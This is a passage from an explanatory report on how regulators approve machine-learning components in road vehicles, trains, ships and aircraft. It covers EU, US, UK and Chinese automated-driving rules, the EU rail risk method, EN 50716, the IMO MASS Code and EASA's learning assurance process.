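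| United Kingdom | Approval authority, then the government for authorisation; some operators need a licence | Vehicle approval, then proof that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Before use, with powers to act afterwards | Outside the self-driving regime; the driver stays responsible |
| China | The industry ministry | Mandatory national standard GB 44721:2026, from July 2027 | Before sale | Outside GB 44721; a separate standard is planned |

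**The European Union** has had an approval route for driverless vehicles since 2022. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer describes the automated driving system and its operational design domain, explains how the system handles failures, and submits its test results. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses these and carries out tests. Germany's authority, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system as a precondition for approval, according to its page *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

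The approval route is narrower than the UN rules. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or run between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. A remote operator may help the vehicle, for instance by confirming a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive it. For cars that still need a driver ready to take over, the Commission relies on UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane.

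The scheme also limits numbers, exempting driverless vehicles from some ordinary approval rules only if no more than 1,500 of a type are registered in the Union each year. The Commission had planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. In March 2026 it published *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which prepares for the removal of the limit, starting with valet parking. Later that month it adopted a delegated regulation that changes the main approval law to match. The limit still applies to robotaxis and driverless lorries.

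The valet parking rules illustrate how an authority can examine a learned detector without certifying it. The manufacturer states the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place that object in the car's path in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp, or in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop each time. It may never exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with anything ahead of it. This collision rule is stricter than the general one for driverless vehicles, and the authority can require it because slow cars can stop in a short distance.

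The test's strictness depends on the object the manufacturer chooses. If the manufacturer chooses a standing child, passing does not show that the car would stop for a crawling toddler. The approval authority has to notice such gaps, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for further scenarios.

An EU approval lets the manufacturer sell the vehicle, but each member state still decides whether and how driverless vehicles may operate on its roads. In November 2026, three European Parliament committees backed a text that would make member states recognise each other's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles, with harmonised minimum requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. Parliament planned to vote on its negotiating position in December, before talks with national governments.

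Supervised systems have their own type approval under UN Regulation No. 171. The text on EUR-Lex classifies them as Level 2 because they perform only parts of the driving task. Tesla Mag, a Tesla news site that produces articles with AI tools, reports in *Portières, conduite automatisée, recharge* that the Netherlands has approved Tesla's supervised system while other states wait for a European decision. It adds that Parliament's announcement leaves open whether mutual recognition would cover such systems.

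In the **United States**, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The law firm Sidley noted in March 2026 that no federal regulation yet covered the safety of automated driving systems. A company certifying a driverless car therefore declares that the car meets the ordinary standards, but makes no formal declaration about how well the software drives.

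A company needs an exemption if its vehicle breaks one of the standards, for instance because it has no mirrors or brake pedal. NHTSA can grant a temporary exemption if the vehicle is as safe overall as a compliant one. As of 2025, the law limited such an exemption to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. Whether a vehicle needs federal review therefore depends on its hardware, even though the ML components and their risks may be the same. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can go on the road without any federal review, but one that runs the same software in a purpose-built cabin without them needs NHTSA's permission first.

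After a vehicle is sold, NHTSA can investigate it and require a recall if it finds a safety defect, even when the vehicle meets every standard. A perception network that repeatedly missed pedestrians could be such a defect.

States decide who may drive on their roads, and some also use that power to regulate driving software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. This is a form of approval before operation, but it covers a company's use of its vehicles, not the sale of a design. The permits do not cover Level 2 systems, which manufacturers can sell under ordinary self-certification, subject to NHTSA's defect powers.

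GTR 26 changes none of this by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply. "Free from unreasonable risk" does not meet that requirement. NHTSA has turned to voluntary guidance instead. In July 2026 it requested comments, due by July 2027, on a new edition that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and driverless deployment. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

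**The United Kingdom** passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. A vehicle will first need general vehicle approval, and Gardner expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical content at that stage. The government may then authorise it as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act calls for safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so the British and UN objectives are close. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If a vehicle has no user in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys.

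The Act clearly distinguishes supervised driver assistance from self-driving. If a person has to watch the road and be ready to intervene, the car is not driving itself, and the person remains the driver in law. The Act also makes it an offence to market a driver assistance system in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself.

Much of this is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. In July 2026, Gardner still listed type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring as needing secondary legislation, guidance or procedures.

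**China** has turned the global text into a mandatory standard faster than the others. It published GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026, the same day the UN sent its notice on Regulation 185. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It adds to an existing approval process, in which manufacturers need the industry ministry's permission to sell a model.

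China's representative told the UN working party in January that the standard builds on the global draft but is more detailed. Its rules for an emergency stop are one example. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must turn on its hazard lights and let the driver intervene throughout, and the driver cannot use the system again until the vehicle has been restarted. An inspector can check each of these rules on a test track much more easily than a requirement to drive like a careful human.

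The standard does not cover supervised systems, which are far more common. According to ministry figures cited in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026), 70% of the new passenger cars sold in China this year have "combined driver-assistance functions". The ministry published a draft of a separate mandatory standard for these functions in September 2025.

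### Approval before sale or enforcement afterwards

People who favour approval before sale argue that a flaw in a model affects every car running the same version, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people near one car. If an authority waits for a defect to cause trouble, thousands of vehicles may already share it. Pedestrians and other drivers also did not choose to accept the risk. California's permits did not prevent a serious accident in October 2023, when a driverless car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, leaving her badly hurt. The permits did let the state stop the service quickly, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

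The main argument against requiring approval before sale is that an authority cannot know enough at that stage. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so a test programme of a few million miles cannot show whether an ADS has a higher or lower death rate than human drivers. Large-scale use produces that evidence, and a long approval process delays it. The delay also means more deaths if the new system turns out to be safer than human drivers. American officials also worry about falling behind. Sidley quotes the Department of Transportation describing its work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

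Supporters of self-certification also value its objective tests, such as whether a car stops within the required distance. A safety case needs judgement, and two competent authorities can judge the same one differently. This matters more under mutual recognition, because a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient, and other countries would have to accept the result. The UN working party has written a guidance document, dated November 2026, to help authorities apply the rules in the same way. Nobody has yet approved a vehicle under Regulation 185, so it is unknown whether they will.

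This is a fair criticism of safety cases, but it does not support the present American system. There are no objective federal tests of how an ADS drives, so a company's self-certification gives the public no objective assurance about its driving. For now, the alternative to an imperfect judgement before sale is no federal judgement.

Approval before sale is useful because it can detect problems such as a badly defined ODD, a car that fails to stop for an object behind a curve, or a company with no system for tracking hazards. It cannot establish that fatal errors are rare enough, so an authority also needs data from vehicles in service and the power to withdraw them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA similarly calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

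Limiting early numbers helps combine the two methods. The EU's cap of 1,500 vehicles a year limits how many people an undiscovered flaw can endanger while the authority gathers evidence, but it also slows the gathering of that evidence. If each of 1,500 robotaxis drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 75 million miles a year, a little less than the distance in which American drivers cause one death on average. A fleet of that size could reveal common faults within months but would take many years to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers.

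## What rail and shipping authorities require

European rail law has one general method for approving anything new on the railway, and the company making the change chooses how to argue that it is safe. Shipping has had an international code for autonomous vessels since July 2026, but no country has to apply it. The EU AI Act leaves trains, marine equipment and aircraft to their own sector laws.

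### The European method for accepting a risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the method for rail. It applies to a "proposer", such as a train operator, a track manager or a manufacturer, who wants to change the railway. The proposer first decides whether the change is significant. The criteria include how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse it afterwards. If the change affects safety but is not significant, the proposer only has to document that decision. Replacing a driver's lookout with a neural network would almost certainly be significant, because the change is new and complex and a failure could kill people.

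For a significant change, the proposer records every reasonably foreseeable hazard and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do this in three ways:

- apply a recognised code of practice that controls the hazard
- compare the system with a similar one that has already proved safe in use
- estimate the risk explicitly and judge the result against acceptance criteria

The proposer can use different ways for different hazards. An independent assessment body, which the proposer usually appoints, examines the work and reports on it, but may not dictate which way to use. The proposer may disagree with the report but must document why. The proposer then declares in writing that it has controlled all the identified risks. When a national safety authority authorises a vehicle based on that declaration, it can ask for more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. EASA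 has much more freedom to ask for extra evidence.

The EU's rail agency, ERA, has been preparing to revise its common safety methods since at least February 2025, the date of the vision document *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025). In August 2026, its page *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* still presented Regulation 402/2013 as the method to follow.

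### A camera-based obstacle detector on a driverless train

*Artificial intelligence* (2023) is a discussion note by EPSF, the French rail safety authority, which admits in it that it has no expertise in machine learning. The note gives the example of a driverless train with a camera that films the track ahead. A trained model classifies the footage as showing no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train carries on if the model detects no obstacle, and brakes hard for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. It speeds up to the permitted maximum for smoke, because a train that stopped beside a trackside fire could catch fire.

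These reactions determine which mistakes are dangerous. If the model mistakes a person for a tree, the train brakes anyway. If it reports no obstacle, the train hits the person, and if it reports smoke, the train may hit the person at a higher speed. EPSF therefore wants to know how often "no obstacle" and "smoke" are wrong, which an overall accuracy score would not show. It would authorise the detector only as part of the whole vehicle, as with road vehicles under Regulation 185, or as part of the whole installation if the equipment is beside the track.

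A code of practice could cover the ordinary parts of this system, such as the link that carries the braking command. Finding one for the model is much harder. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised on the railway, or the proposer must justify it to the assessment body. safe.trAIn (2025), a set of slides from a research project on driverless regional trains, lists the lack of a rail safety standard for AI perception among the project's main difficulties. A proposer could offer a standard from another sector, but aviation's is still a draft.

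A system used for comparison must have a proven record and similar functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions. Existing driverless metros are a poor match for a train on an open line because they mostly rely on closed tracks to keep people out of the way. A human driver performs the same function in the same conditions, but through very different interfaces. Comparison will not be possible until another detector has built up a record on a comparable line.

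When no comparable system exists, the proposer can only use explicit estimation for the model's errors. EPSF reaches the same conclusion for disruptive innovations in general. The regulation sets targets for electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further after showing that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours.

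Hitting one person on the track counts as the smaller kind of accident, and hitting a boulder and derailing a full train counts as the larger. The proposer bases the target on the most credible unsafe consequence, so deciding which consequence that is can alone change the target a hundredfold. The proposer can use an easier target if barriers outside the system, such as fences, keep the railway equally safe, or if the proposer can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. The accident record of human drivers could support the second argument, even though a driver would not qualify as a reference system.

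Suppose, with invented numbers, that a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses one person in 10,000. The train then fails to brake for someone once in ten million hours, which just meets the easier target. If fog and dusk raise the true miss rate to one in 1,000, the failure rate is ten times the target. The regulation requires an estimate accurate enough that minor changes in its assumptions do not significantly change the requirements. Such accuracy is difficult to achieve when the error rate depends as heavily on the pictures as it did for the runway detectors. EPSF asks how many tests would be enough to prove the figure but does not answer.

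Even with a good estimate, a proposer who relies on the numerical targets must also control systematic failures through processes from commonly acknowledged standards. For rail software, the relevant standard is EN 50716. The regulation defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. A model that keeps missing people in dark clothing at dusk fits this definition.

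### How the software standards treat machine learning

In November 2023, CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, replaced the software standard EN 50128 with EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). EN 50716 grades software by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding, and has a "basic integrity" grade below SIL 1.

The standard lists techniques for designing software and rates each one at each level. For basic integrity, it makes no recommendation for or against machine learning. From SIL 1 to SIL 4, machine learning is "positively Not Recommended". A developer can still use it but must record the reasons in the quality assurance plan. An assessor must accept the combinations of techniques that the standard approves, and only checks that the developer applied them correctly. None of those combinations includes machine learning, so a developer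 who uses it has to persuade the assessor to accept it, and the assessor may refuse.

An annex explains the poor rating. Some of its reasons also apply in aviation, such as incomplete training data and the lack of any meaningful measure of test coverage. The annex adds that a small change to a picture can completely change how a model classifies an object, because the model has learned statistical correlations rather than causes. CENELEC considered it "not yet possible to be confident" that existing or emerging techniques could solve these problems.

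The committee has not softened its position since. In April 2026 it circulated a draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* that adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The draft clarifies that the rating concerns software that runs in service and does not directly apply to tools that help developers write code or draft test cases. The comment period closed on 26 June 2026, and a standards catalogue lists April 2027 as the publication date.

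IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard for safety-related electronic systems, is slightly more permissive. According to Milburn and Erskine (2019), it makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and recommends against it at higher levels.

Neither standard gives much help to a developer who still wants to use machine learning. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes properties, risks and methods for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. This technical report is only informative, but a developer could cite it in the justification that EN 50716 requires.

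Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says on its page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that developers will use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed and the series includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Once the series is published and rail assessors accept it, proposers might be able to use it as a code of practice under Regulation 402/2013, which would make the first of the three ways available again.

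### A rail trial in which the model only proposes

Siemens engineers Zeller and Schnitzer write in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025) that a driverless regional train needs new functions such as obstacle detection to replace the driver, and that machine learning can provide them. In a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC), the French company CLEARSY tested a way of using machine learning for such functions without having to certify the model.

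CLEARSY (2026) considers it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to turn a trained model into an algorithm that people can verify. It kept the model but changed its output. In the system described in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, a neural network examines the camera images and may propose that the track is clear. A separate program, the safety controller, decides whether to accept the proposal by checking it against rules about the geometry of the path, including whether the rails are parallel, the right distance apart and plausibly curved.

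This design uses the second arrangement in TR 5469, in which a conventional safety function protects equipment that uses AI. Developers can write requirements for the controller, trace its code and measure its test coverage, so EN 50716 suits it well. The company says safety depends only on the controller, so developers don't need to justify how the neural network works internally.

That claim depends on what a geometry check can detect. A car on a level crossing would hide the rails and make the check fail. But a child standing between the rails, or a branch hanging above them, might leave both rails visible with the right spacing and curvature, and a controller that checks only geometry could then accept a wrong proposal. A controller strict enough to catch every such case might also stop trains on clear track. The published evidence is the company's own account of a proof of concept, although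 CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) says UIC will publish a methodology and a recommendation based on the work.

Machine learning has an easier role in maintenance. FP3-IAM4Rail (2025), a European research project, describes ARGO, a vehicle for inspecting the underside of trains, and gives the example of an anomaly score for a torn electrical connection. A technician who receives a high score can inspect the part. This human check protects much better against false alarms than against missed defects because, as EPSF points out about systems that assist people, nobody can question a warning that was never given.

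### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes it as having "entered into force as a non-mandatory code", so governments may use it but do not have to.

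IMO plans to make the code binding. Its safety committee was due to set up a working group in December 2026 to design an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the voluntary version. IMO will use the results to develop a mandatory version in 2028. It expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The IMO considers a ship autonomous if its technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention". NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft of the code, says it also covers remotely operated ships and applies even when there is a crew on board. Under the IMO's definition, a ship can be autonomous whether its software follows handwritten rules or relies on a neural network. A network that only warns a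 human lookout would not make a ship autonomous.

People ashore may control a ship from a remote operations centre, and the code has requirements for these centres and for the ship's connection to them. The master always has overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore. Drafts of the code set operating limits in an "operational envelope", which is the maritime counterpart of an ODD but also covers the ship's modes of control. A ship that could no longer stay within the envelope had to enter a planned fallback state. The right fallback depends on where the ship is, since it can often stop safely in open water but may drift into danger in a narrow channel.

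IMO (2026) said when announcing the adoption that the overall aim is safety equivalent to that of a conventional ship. Its announcements give no maximum failure rate like the one for trains, so someone has to decide what equivalence means for a camera system that replaces a lookout.

### Who approves the ship

That decision falls to the flag state, the country that registers the ship and is responsible for certifying it under IMO's treaties. Most flag states delegate much of the inspection to classification societies, private organisations that publish technical rules for ships, survey the ships, and often issue certificates on a government's behalf. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the classification society DNV, describes the new code as goal-based. A goal-based code states what a ship must achieve but not how, so classification societies will have to supply much of the technical detail, including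 how to test a learned detector.

Shipowners can choose both the flag and the classification society, and they pay the society, so they can look for the most lenient ones, as carmakers could under Regulation 185. Rail has a similar weakness because proposers usually appoint their own assessment bodies, though European law requires those bodies to be accredited or officially recognised. While the code remains voluntary, two flag states can reach different conclusions about the same ship. The experience-building phase will be useful if governments share those conclusions and the evidence behind them.

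A trial that predates the code shows what a learned component might do at sea. In 2022 the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a small research vessel developed by the marine research organisation ProMare with IBM, crossed the Atlantic with nobody on board. Neural networks recognised ships, buoys and other hazards in its camera images. Separate, conventionally programmed software applied the international collision-avoidance rules and limited which manoeuvres the vessel could choose.

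The Mayflower's rules engine could respond only to objects that the sensors had found, so its rules about giving way were no protection against a boat that the networks had missed. CLEARSY's controller, by contrast, examines the same input as the network and can reject the network's answer. The Mayflower also had radar and received the position signals that many ships broadcast, but a small wooden boat with no transmitter may show up poorly on radar. To detect such a boat, the Mayflower would have depended most on its cameras.

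## How a model is specified, trained and documented for approval

Nobody can read a neural network's rules from its weights, so an authority has to rely partly on records of how the developer built the network. EASA calls the planned work behind those records "learning assurance" and describes it step by step in Issue 02 of its non-binding concept paper, published in March 2024.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side until a programmer can write code, then go up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA's process forms a W, with two downward and two upward strokes. On the first upward stroke, developers test the trained model on their own computers, and on the second they test the flight version on the flight computer. They often go back a step, for example to collect more data after a poor test result.

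EASA addresses its objectives to the applicant. The last column of this table restates them as questions for an assessor.

| Step | What goes in | Record that comes out | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Requirements and operating conditions of the whole system | Numbered requirements, ODD parameters with their ranges, data quality requirements | Does each ODD parameter trace to a condition of the system where one exists? Have experts reviewed the ranges? |
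| Data management | ODD and data quality requirements | Labelled data sets and a history of every operation on them | Can the developer reproduce each set from its sources? Does it cover the ODD? |
| Training | Training and validation data, choice of model and settings | Trained model, training curves, description of the hardware and software used | Can the developer repeat the training with a similar result? |
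| Model verification | Trained model and test data | Results for performance, stability and robustness | Do the results meet the requirements, and did they reach the safety assessment? |
| Implementation | Description of the trained model, limits of the flight computer | Executable model and a list of every conversion | Did any conversion change the model's behaviour beyond the agreed tolerance? |
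| Verification on the flight computer | Executable model, test data, real interfaces and sensors | Second set of results | Can the developer explain every difference from the first set? |
| Final check | All earlier records | Confirmation that the verification is complete | Do the tests cover the requirements and the ODD? |

### From the ODD to data requirements

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions for the ML component. Carmakers usually use one name for both. A landing system might operate in light rain while its runway detector's ODD excludes rain, so another sensor has to detect the runway when it rains. The ODD can occasionally be wider than the operational domain, because training on a broader range of data may improve the model. The ODD also includes conditions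 that only the component experiences, such as the camera's contrast or the blur from vibration.

Suppose the detector must work in clear daylight. The developer first defines "daylight" as a measurable range, say a sun at least six degrees above the horizon, and then works out how the sun's height within that range affects image properties such as brightness, glare and shadows. The data requirement might then call for images from four bands of sun height at 50 airports, taken with the aircraft's own type of camera. Each image would need a recorded time and place so that a reviewer could calculate the sun's position, and the labelled runway corners would have to be accurate to two pixels. These numbers are invented, but EASA expects the applicant to set requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin, relevance to the intended use, and protection against corruption.

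The developer also has to plan for unusual data. An edge case is rare or extreme in one condition, while a corner case is rare or extreme in several at once. The developer can exclude physically impossible corner cases if the reason is recorded. The data may also contain values outside the ODD, or faulty entries that look normal, such as a plausible but wrong time of day. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses categories like these to work out how each kind of data could affect the surrounding system, and which assurance activities or design features would reduce the effect. Its approach contributes to the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983.

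Covering every combination of ODD parameters soon becomes impractical. If the detector's ODD has six parameters (distance, sun height, visibility, sideways offset, runway surface and surroundings) with four possible values each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. For its final check, EASA asks for a performance evaluation that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are only 240 to cover. Each image covers 15 of these, one from each pair, so about 20 well-chosen images could cover all 240.

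Those 20 images would leave more than 4,000 full combinations untested. They would also miss most of the 1,280 combinations of three values, because 20 images can contain at most 400 of them. Suppose the detector fails when a low sun shines on a wet runway beside a lake, because the runway and the water reflect the light equally and the edge between them disappears. The tests might include a low sun on a wet runway among fields, a low sun on a dry runway beside a lake, and a high sun on a wet runway beside a lake. Together, these cover every pair of values involved in the failure, yet the detector could pass all three.

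Pair coverage also depends on how finely the developer divides each condition, which EASA does not specify for this check. If "wet" is a single value, one image of a damp runway covers it, and the test set may include no images of standing water. The check is good at exposing a careless test set, such as one with no low-sun images at short range, but it gives little information about how often the detector fails.

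### Judging whether the data are good enough

A complete data set covers the whole operational design domain, and a representative one contains each condition about as often as the aircraft will meet it. These aims can conflict. If fog patches appear on one approach in 200, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 50 with fog, which may be too few to learn from. Adding 2,000 more fog images makes the set more complete but no longer representative. A developer can handle this by reporting the error rate for fog separately and weighting it by how often fog occurs, if that frequency is known.

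EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. With the 4,096 combinations above, 100,000 images would average about 24 per cell, but real collections cluster around common conditions and leave many cells empty. For simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. These methods work only for properties that somebody has listed and measured, and EASA concedes that codifying every background that might appear in an image is impossible.

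The agency commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for better methods. The aerospace consultancy Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. According to *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024), the team reviewed more than 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They then tried the most suitable methods on small practice data sets, larger familiar ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

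One method for checking a data set reduces many-dimensional data to a two- or three-dimensional plot, where an empty area may indicate missing data. Another uses entropy, a measure of how much information a sample contains, to find regions so complex that the data set probably has too few examples of them. A third compares training and test samples to see whether they have similar characteristics.

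None of these methods measured completeness or representativeness directly. Belkacem and colleagues found that all of them gave "fuzzy" information that needed expert analysis, and that none was enough alone. The methods were useful on tables and images but not on the numerical representations of speech. A proper check requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the system will encounter, and developers rarely have that information. A gap in one of these plots gives the developer something to investigate, but an assessor can learn less from the absence of gaps, because the plot may not show the condition that matters.

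Label quality needs a separate check. EASA lists annotation mistakes among the errors that the applicant has to find, and wants written annotation requirements even when an outside company does the labelling. A second annotator will usually catch random mistakes, but a misunderstanding that all the annotators share is harder to find. For example, some runways have a stretch of pavement before the painted threshold where aircraft may not land. If every annotator includes that stretch in the box they draw around the runway, the detector will learn to include it too, and will still score well because the test labels contain the same mistake.

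Developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's weights to the training data, use the validation data to compare versions of the model, and keep the test data for the end. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two and to consist of real data as far as possible. With video, sets that share no images can still be far from independent, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test mostly measures the model's memory. Testing on airports that were kept out of the training data entirely is a much better way to check whether the detector can find a runway it has never seen.

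A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the model fails and the developer changes the data or training settings in response, the test results have influenced the next version. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer has to collect a new one. An assessor should ask how many earlier versions the developer ran on the final test data.

### Training and the first verification

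Before training starts, the applicant records the type of model, the training algorithm, the starting values and the settings. The applicant also records the loss function, which measures how wrong each output is and whose value training is meant to reduce. EASA asks how the loss function relates to the performance the system needs. A loss function that treats a five-pixel error the same at every distance may suit a general object detector but not a runway detector used for landing, where the most important errors are those that shift the calculated position furthest.

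The applicant then has to show that the training is reproducible. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the training images, so a repeat run may produce different weights. EASA wants an analysis of how much the result changes when the developer varies the starting values, replaces some of the data or adds labelling errors. If two runs with the same settings produce detectors that fail on different runways, evidence about one detector is of little use for judging the training process.

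Many developers adapt a model that someone else has already trained. EASA allows this if the applicant assesses whether the original purpose and ODD fit the new use. The applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives, but has to meet those objectives directly if the documentation is inadequate. This could exclude many openly available vision models, because their developers have not published all their training data. Without that data, an applicant cannot rule out that the original training included some of the test images.

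For the first verification, the developer runs the trained model on the test data and sends the results to the engineers assessing the whole system's safety. EASA distinguishes stability from robustness. A stable model gives nearly the same answer when ordinary disturbances, such as camera noise, slightly change the input. A robust model copes with adverse conditions, including rare ones within the ODD, inputs from outside it, and inputs designed to cause an error. EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data.

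The MLEAP team's target for damage detection was 95 per cent accuracy, and its report raises the question of how the errors in the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. If a model misses dents at random, it may find many of them in a second photograph, but more photographs of the same area will not help if it misses nearly every dent near a row of rivets.

### Moving the model to the flight computer

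Developers train models on powerful computers, but an aircraft's computer has less memory and processing power. They may therefore compress the model by pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little, or by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

Quantisation can introduce errors. Suppose a network reports a runway when its score reaches 0.50, and its score for one hazy image is the sum of three weights, 0.174 + 0.164 + 0.164 = 0.502. If the developer rounds each weight to two decimal places to save memory, the score becomes 0.17 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.49, and the network no longer reports the runway.

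A real network has far more weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Compression usually doesn't change the result for clear images with high scores. Images with scores close to the limit are at risk, and they may come mostly from one difficult condition, such as haze. If hazy images make up 1 per cent of the test set and the compressed model misses an extra fifth of them, the overall score falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The assessor therefore needs to compare the original and compressed models separately for each condition.

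EASA assigns any optimisation that changes the model's behaviour to the training stage, where the developer has to verify the changed model. Optimisations that leave the behaviour intact can stay in the implementation stage. EASA gives quantisation as an example of the first kind and a switch to fixed-point arithmetic as an example of the second, although storing weights in fixed-point form is often a way of quantising them. The tolerance that the applicant sets for differences between the original and optimised models' outputs decides which stage applies. An assessor should check that this tolerance comes from the safety assessment and not from the differences that the compressed model happened to produce.

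Even without compression, the model's results can differ on the flight computer, which may use different mathematical libraries or do its calculations in a different order. The second verification therefore repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests with the executable model. The developer tests it on the flight computer and then in its subsystem, connected to representative equipment and the real sensors. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that changing the platform later requires a new impact analysis and that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run, so EASA says they will need their own guidance.

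### The process applied to real designs

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied the early steps to PYCASX, research software modelled on the collision avoidance system ACAS X. The ACAS X advice tables are hard to fit on certified avionics, so PYCASX replaces them with neural networks that take up less memory.

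The team first defined the operational domain of the whole system. It covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, speeds up to 600 knots, and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute. It excludes adverse weather and requires every aircraft to broadcast its position. The team then broke the system down into functions and found that only the choice of advice used machine learning. One network gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice, so the team gave each its own operational design domain (ODD). Each ODD entry also records the expected distribution of the data and the sensor that supplies them.

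Operating conditions have to be converted into data requirements for the vertical network, because its output depends on the height difference between the two aircraft rather than their absolute altitude. The largest difference it needs to handle follows from the maximum vertical speed and the time left before the aircraft are closest. For example, if one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute and the other descends at the same rate, a network that looks 30 seconds ahead needs data for differences of up to 5,000 feet. A reviewer can trace this calculation from the aircraft's performance to the data set.

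Other links are weaker. Developers sort conditions into those that set a physical range and those that affect how the data are distributed. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting is partly subjective, so two competent teams could derive different ODDs from the same system. The trace also becomes indirect at the network itself. The ODD shapes the data, and the data influence the model's design, but developers cannot tell which patterns in the data a deep network relies on.

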